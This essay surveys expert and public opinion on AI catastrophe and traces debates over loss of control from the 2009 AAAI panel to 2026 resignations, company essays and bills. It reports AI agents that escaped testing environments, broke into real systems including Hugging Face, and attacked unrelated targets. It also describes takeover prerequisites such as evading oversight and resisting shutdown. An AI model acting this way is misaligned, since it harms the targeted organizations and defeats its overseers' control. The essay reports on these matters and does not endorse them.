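In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked researchers for the reasons behind their views. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, about 10 percent. A fellowship for AI safety researchers paid for the survey, and its members made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

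Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers formed two clusters:

- People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner.
- People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to believe that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

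The clusters are tendencies, and many people do not fit neatly into either. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought such risks were overstated. Someone can consistently hold both opinions by thinking that a danger deserves attention but gets too much.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, or knew only the name. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it fairly well or better. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew this idea well, 15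 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That would support the charge that many experts dismiss a danger they have not studied. But the influence could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary. A link between familiarity and worry therefore doesn't show that skeptics would change their minds if they studied the research.

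Skeptics could also use the survey to make the same charge in reverse, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Both correlations could partly reflect the respondents who work on safety professionally, who know its terms and chose the job because they are worried. There were very few of them, apparently only seven, since their average scores are all multiples of one seventh.

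The survey included an experiment that could have helped decide between these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions changed only slightly, and by about the same amount whichever text people read. But five minutes of reading teaches people little, and fewer than 90 people were left by that stage, so each text had only about 22 readers. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is also modest. At −0.23, it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

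### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and successful forecasters every month. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind than in surveys that recruit new people each time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026, found that both experts and forecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had in the summer of 2025.

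An earlier result from the panel was misreported. *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prizewinning novels and developing new cures for cancer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid, would have been reported as seeing a 20 percent chance of rapid progress instead of zero. The institute later corrected its wording.

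The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts about AI's future and reported in 2026 that most think governance is failing. Their main worries included disruption of the job market, but most were about losing political authority, such as the decline of democracy and AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

### What the public thinks

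In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 members of the public some of the same questions. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The question did not mention superintelligence, so people may have been thinking about jobs or fake videos.

Polls have found widespread fear of an AI catastrophe. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. Fifty-three percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that people would lose control of it. Yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The essay discusses how such a belief affects people who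 keep using AI, a question close to the one Günther Anders asked about the atomic bomb. The effect may be very small, since people can tick "somewhat likely" in a survey without much conviction.

Politico published a poll in September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

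The 2025 poll asked how likely destruction was, while the 2026 poll asked how large the risk was. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might reasonably call that a significant risk, but would not call extinction likely. The difference between the 53 percent in 2025 and the 37 percent who chose one of the top two answers in 2026 therefore doesn't show that fear fell. For the same reason, these polls don't show how much more worried the public is than the researchers in Grace's surveys, who gave numbers.

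In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The first option combines two opinions, so people who find today's AI disappointing but consider more powerful AI dangerous could choose a pause only by also agreeing that AI is good enough. The poll's margin of error of 2.2 percentage points accounts for sampling error, but not for problems with a question's wording.

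The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This total combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe and controllable, a position that a company confident of meeting that condition could share.

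Americans are less cynical about the AI industry's warnings than many of the industry's critics are. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders are sincere when they warn that the technology could kill everyone, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

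## How scientists, companies and the press have argued about loss of control

AI leaders joined the public argument about loss of control late, and pollsters now ask whether they are sincere. In 2009 a panel of prominent AI scientists considered the issue and saw little reason for alarm. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several large AI companies were asking governments to help them slow down.

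### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and its members included Oren Etzioni. The association asked the panel to examine "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties and to consider whether policies should constrain autonomous systems. Horvitz recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that one group studied the near term, another the more speculative long term, and a third the legal and ethical questions.

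The panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California, on the model of a 1975 meeting there about recombinant DNA. The biologists had already suspended some of their experiments and used their meeting to agree on rules for resuming them, whereas no AI experiment seemed to need suspending.

Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that most panelists doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. The panelists suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But they also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The interim report gave little of the reasoning behind the scientists' comfort, so outsiders had almost nothing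 to check.

The public may have been harder to reassure than the panelists expected. In July 2009, *The New York Times* covered their meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

The panelists called the radical outcomes unlikely rather than impossible, so they did not commit Clarke's failure of imagination. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the 2009 warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Learning that AI was advancing faster than they expected gave them a good reason to think about control sooner, but no new evidence about whether control would fail.

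Horvitz turned the panel's work into the One Hundred Year Study, or AI100. Its first report, in 2016, contained the sentence about superhuman robots that Stuart Russell criticized.

### The 2014 article and the 2015 letter

In the spring of 2014 the film *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, gave four scientists an occasion to write about AI. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Russell was the only AI researcher among them. Their article appeared in the *Huffington Post* under a title about "transcending complacency", and then in *The Independent*. It ran roughly as follows:

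1. No physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.
2. A machine that could improve its own design might advance explosively, as I. J. Good had argued.
3. Such a machine could outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders, so its long-term effects would depend on whether anyone could control it at all.
4. Hardly anyone was doing serious research on this outside a few small nonprofit institutes.

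They compared the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilization that planned to arrive in a few decades, and answering, "call us when you get here". The aliens in this comparison have said they are coming, while the skeptics disputed whether superintelligence was coming, so the comparison suits people who already expect it. The fourth point was easier to verify and did not depend on a date.

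Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year and alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates, among others. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes that Musk then set out to build human-level AI himself.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Hawking, Musk, Horvitz, Selman, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Hinton and LeCun now disagree completely about the danger, but both could sign because the letter emphasized AI's benefits and called only for research on making systems do what people want, which did not require believing that superintelligence was near. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and in July it awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 teams.

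### Two statements and a debate in 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding letter. Its signatories asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" they asked. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, and the number of signatures passed 30,000. Anyone could add a name online, and early versions of the list included people who had not signed, such as LeCun.

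No leading company stopped. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Some critics, including Emily Bender, thought the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people well, so he doubts that researchers would have learned much from the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is too dismissive, because OpenAI's Superalignment team ran its weak-to-strong experiments on GPT-4 that same year and learned that human feedback alone would probably not be enough. Governments could also have used the time. But he is right that researchers can now study AI agents that actually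 deceive and cheat.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability and proposed no policy, but that also made it hard to act on. Lennard (2026) observes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the world's efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war do not set a reassuring standard.

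The Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held one in Toronto in June on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because their side gained more votes during the debate. A newspaper could have reported either that the skeptics won or that almost two thirds of the audience still saw an existential threat.

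The net change of three percentage points doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The net change would have been the same if 10 percent of the audience had moved to the skeptics' side and 7 percent had moved the other way. The motion was also so vague that someone who saw a 1 percent chance of extinction and someone who saw a 50 percent chance could both have voted for it.

Interest then faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people moved on to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. In his January essay, Amodei blamed some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, who he said used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable. People may also have become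 used to chatbots that had not harmed them.

### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell did, as did Prince Harry and two former presidential advisers, Steve Bannon (under Trump) and Susan Rice (under Obama).

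The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month delay, but this prohibition could last forever. The signatories did not say how to enforce it. Their first condition resembles the standard OpenAI set for itself in 2023, when it promised to convince researchers that it had solved superintelligence alignment. But OpenAI intended to keep building more capable systems while it looked for a solution, whereas the signatories wanted proof before anyone built superintelligence. Skeptics could object that people learn to make technologies safe by building them. The prohibition would still allow experiments on weaker systems, so this objection holds only if those experiments reveal too little about superintelligence.

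### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two announcements about a week apart in the summer of 2026 made the danger easier to picture. Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic said their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations. At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

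On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted this fear more readily in private.

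Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger's reply, in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was making an honest effort but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system, and that it was unclear whether it would have one in time. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models more capable than people, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

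Hubinger's claim about whether Anthropic has a plan deserves more trust than his 10 percent figure. He did not publish a calculation behind the figure, but the claim about a plan concerns his own department, so he is in an excellent position to know and has little reason to exaggerate. Marks's observation is harder to interpret. Senior employees may be more worried because they know more, or because people who were already worried founded the company.

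Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He left after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, though, so giving up his Anthropic shares doesn't entirely rule out a financial interest in AI.

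Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Leike was far more senior than Coxon, so credentials do not explain the difference.

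Lichtenberg points to the growing unpopularity of data centers. In one poll, 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved over the summer to pause or restrict them. He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's view.

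According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

### What the critics said

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a Fortune commentary, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon named no project that somebody could shut down and no leader who should resign, and he published no emails or screenshots. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either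 company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

Coxon did mention remedies. Hajdari, in *'A gamble with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought the summer's incidents had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible, and that it might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also called for international cooperation in a Fox News appearance, according to The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, which criticized him for it. These proposals are broad, and Forlini's complaint is fair only if it means that they lack detail.

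The demand for documents suits Coxon's case less well. Screenshots can prove that a company broke its rules, but he was complaining about a race that could be dangerous even if everyone followed the rules. Evidence about competition and model behavior would be more relevant, and some of it is already public. Forlini still thought the resignation was valuable if it encouraged better-informed colleagues to speak.

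Cal Newport, a computer scientist, was angry at the companies for a different reason. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that "AI could kill all humans" makes one narrow product sound like an unstoppable force. The product is an agent, a conventional program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. The worrying ones, Newport writes, have four further properties:

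1. They have powerful hacking tools.
2. Developers have removed the safeguards that make the language model refuse dangerous requests.
3. Few or no checks limit which commands the program will carry out.
4. They run for a long time, sometimes for days, without human supervision, and never give up.

Newport's solution is to stop building systems like this, which he compares to horses carrying Gatling guns through Times Square. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop with almost no loss of expected revenue, and suspects they continue because they hope such agents will lead them to superintelligence. He doesn't believe agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they could still do enormous damage.

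This is one of the most useful criticisms because Newport names something that people could forbid. He also shows that someone can reject the idea of superintelligence from language models and still want strict limits on them. But he probably underestimates the drawbacks of a ban. Customers pay for agents that finish long jobs unsupervised, so the fourth property is close to what companies most want to sell. Companies also give models hacking tools to find out how dangerous the models are, so a ban on all such systems would have prevented the summer's break-ins but also stopped some of these tests.

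Natasha Lennard of The Intercept made the distraction argument, objecting in particular that the executives began to talk about extinction just as opposition to data centers was spreading and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lichtenberg uses the same backlash to explain why people listened to Coxon, so it fits both a cynical explanation and an innocent one. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm, which would be unexpected if the alarm were a sales campaign.

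Other critics thought different dangers mattered more. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considered AI companies' damage to the environment the greater threat. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press was overlooking the collapse of the agencies that should protect the public. If he is right about the agencies, there is more reason to worry about superintelligence, because the same government would have to regulate it.

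Some scientists doubted the technical claim instead. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern. He expected progress to continue and thought it might or might not speed up.

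Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* drew a simpler conclusion from the warnings and asked why private companies have so much power over humanity's future. Anthropic usually answers that less careful developers would take its place if it stopped. Coxon had heard that answer from his colleagues and called the result a gamble that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack".

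### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group.

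Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is more specific than most warnings, but if no such attack happens, people could still argue about whether one was possible.

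His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

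Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that progress should be slower. President Trump disagreed, and The Moderate Voice's *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster* paraphrased his answer as "hell, no". His administration still adopted some of the same ideas. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

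Some in the press thought Amodei had not gone far enough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, pointed to his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), warned that a disaster could provoke the public and lead governments to overregulate, so companies that wanted fast progress also needed stronger safeguards. An opinion article in The Irish Times, *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), called slowing down hard but right.

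Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, suspected that the proposal was bound to fail from the start. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller worried more that it might succeed. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, first published the day before Amodei's essay, Stoller (2026) argued that letting the builders of AI decide how society governs them was a more immediate danger than extinction.

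### Proposals in Congress

On September 3, before Coxon spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw the development of superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

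The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift their prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied. It would also need a definition of superintelligence that works in court. Bostrom's definition is adequate for philosophy, but a prosecutor using it would have to show that a company was developing a system that would greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, before anyone had seen what the system could do. The pause on other advanced AI might be easier to enforce, because a regulator could decide which systems it covers by something measurable, such as the computing power used to train them.

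Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed a much more modest bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology monitor how developers use AI to do AI research. This would not slow anyone down, but it would address a real gap, since outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The editorial board of *The New York Times* also called for restraint that month, pointing out that societies have held back technologies before. Its editorial, about dangerous innovations, prompted Sasha Mudd's essay. Mudd's doubt about whether people will recognize the danger in time seems less pressing now that senators and company heads are describing it on television, although they may not grasp what they are describing.

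### Anthropic's delay and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This was awkward for Amodei, who had argued for slowing down, and ABC News put the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding partly supports him, since the acceleration was the first reason he gave for slowing down, but it also shows that his company had not yet slowed down very much.

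On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

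The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common the fear is in companies with thousands of employees. But the report gives reason to doubt that withholding a model is enough. As Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

Six days later, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and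 people would lose its benefits. He also believed that companies could build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less substantial next to METR's figure. At double speed, progress that would take a year at the late-2025 rate takes six months. It would take about seven and a half months even if all work had stopped for six weeks, which it did not. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the next, at most a quarter of the time Amodei wants the law to require.

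Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful management can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that safe practices are possible and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic can lead this race only by also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages competitors to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors but also speeds up the field.

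David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the opposite side, Axios reported in December. He called it "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit from expensive rules because the expense is harder on smaller competitors. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

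The charge is plausible about rules in general but less convincing about this plan. Amodei wants the law to cover the most advanced AI, which few small companies can afford to build. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes giving companies that comply any protection from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. The details could still favor Anthropic, for instance if the law required tests that only its researchers knew how to run. Critics would do better to look for clauses like that than to treat an executive's support for regulation as proof of bad faith.

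### What changed and what stayed the same

| Episode | Who spoke | Evidence they relied on | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Leading AI researchers | Their own expert judgment | Reassurance for the public, and research on verifying behavior |
| Article, 2014 | Three physicists and an AI researcher | Physics and Good's argument | Serious research |
| Open letter, 2015 | AI researchers, physicists and executives | Recent progress in AI | Research on making AI robust and beneficial |
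| Pause letter, 2023 | Researchers, Musk and others | GPT-4 and competition between laboratories | A pause of at least six months |
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Researchers and heads of AI companies | None given | A global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Researchers, politicians and celebrities | The companies' stated goal of superintelligence | A prohibition with conditions for lifting it |
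| Coxon and Amodei, 2026 | People who build the most advanced AI | Break-ins by AI agents, and faster research | Slower development, inspection and new laws |

The warnings that Selman's colleagues found alarmist came from outsiders, so skeptics could say that those outsiders did not understand AI. They cannot say the same of Hubinger, so critics now ask what he and his employer gain from the warning.

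The evidence has improved too, but it is still limited. Wiener had to use an imaginary bottle factory as his example, whereas Amodei can cite an investigation of a real attack. That attack shows that today's agents can escape a test and do things nobody asked for, but not that they could permanently keep control from people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. People who expect this still rely on a forecast, as the 2014 article did.

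The demands have not grown steadily. Amodei asks for less than the signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. But his proposals are more detailed, and his company has begun to carry out some of them.

Competition is still the main reason companies give for continuing. None stopped in 2023, and Anthropic kept working on its models in 2026 after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Because of this competition, Amodei now wants governments to bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) describes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as begging the government to limit them.

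No one has produced a method for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it had no solution, and Hubinger said much the same about Anthropic in 2026. The AAAI panelists thought a large-scale loss of control was unlikely, but they still wanted research on verifying what complex systems will do. Amodei wants to use the extra time for similar research.
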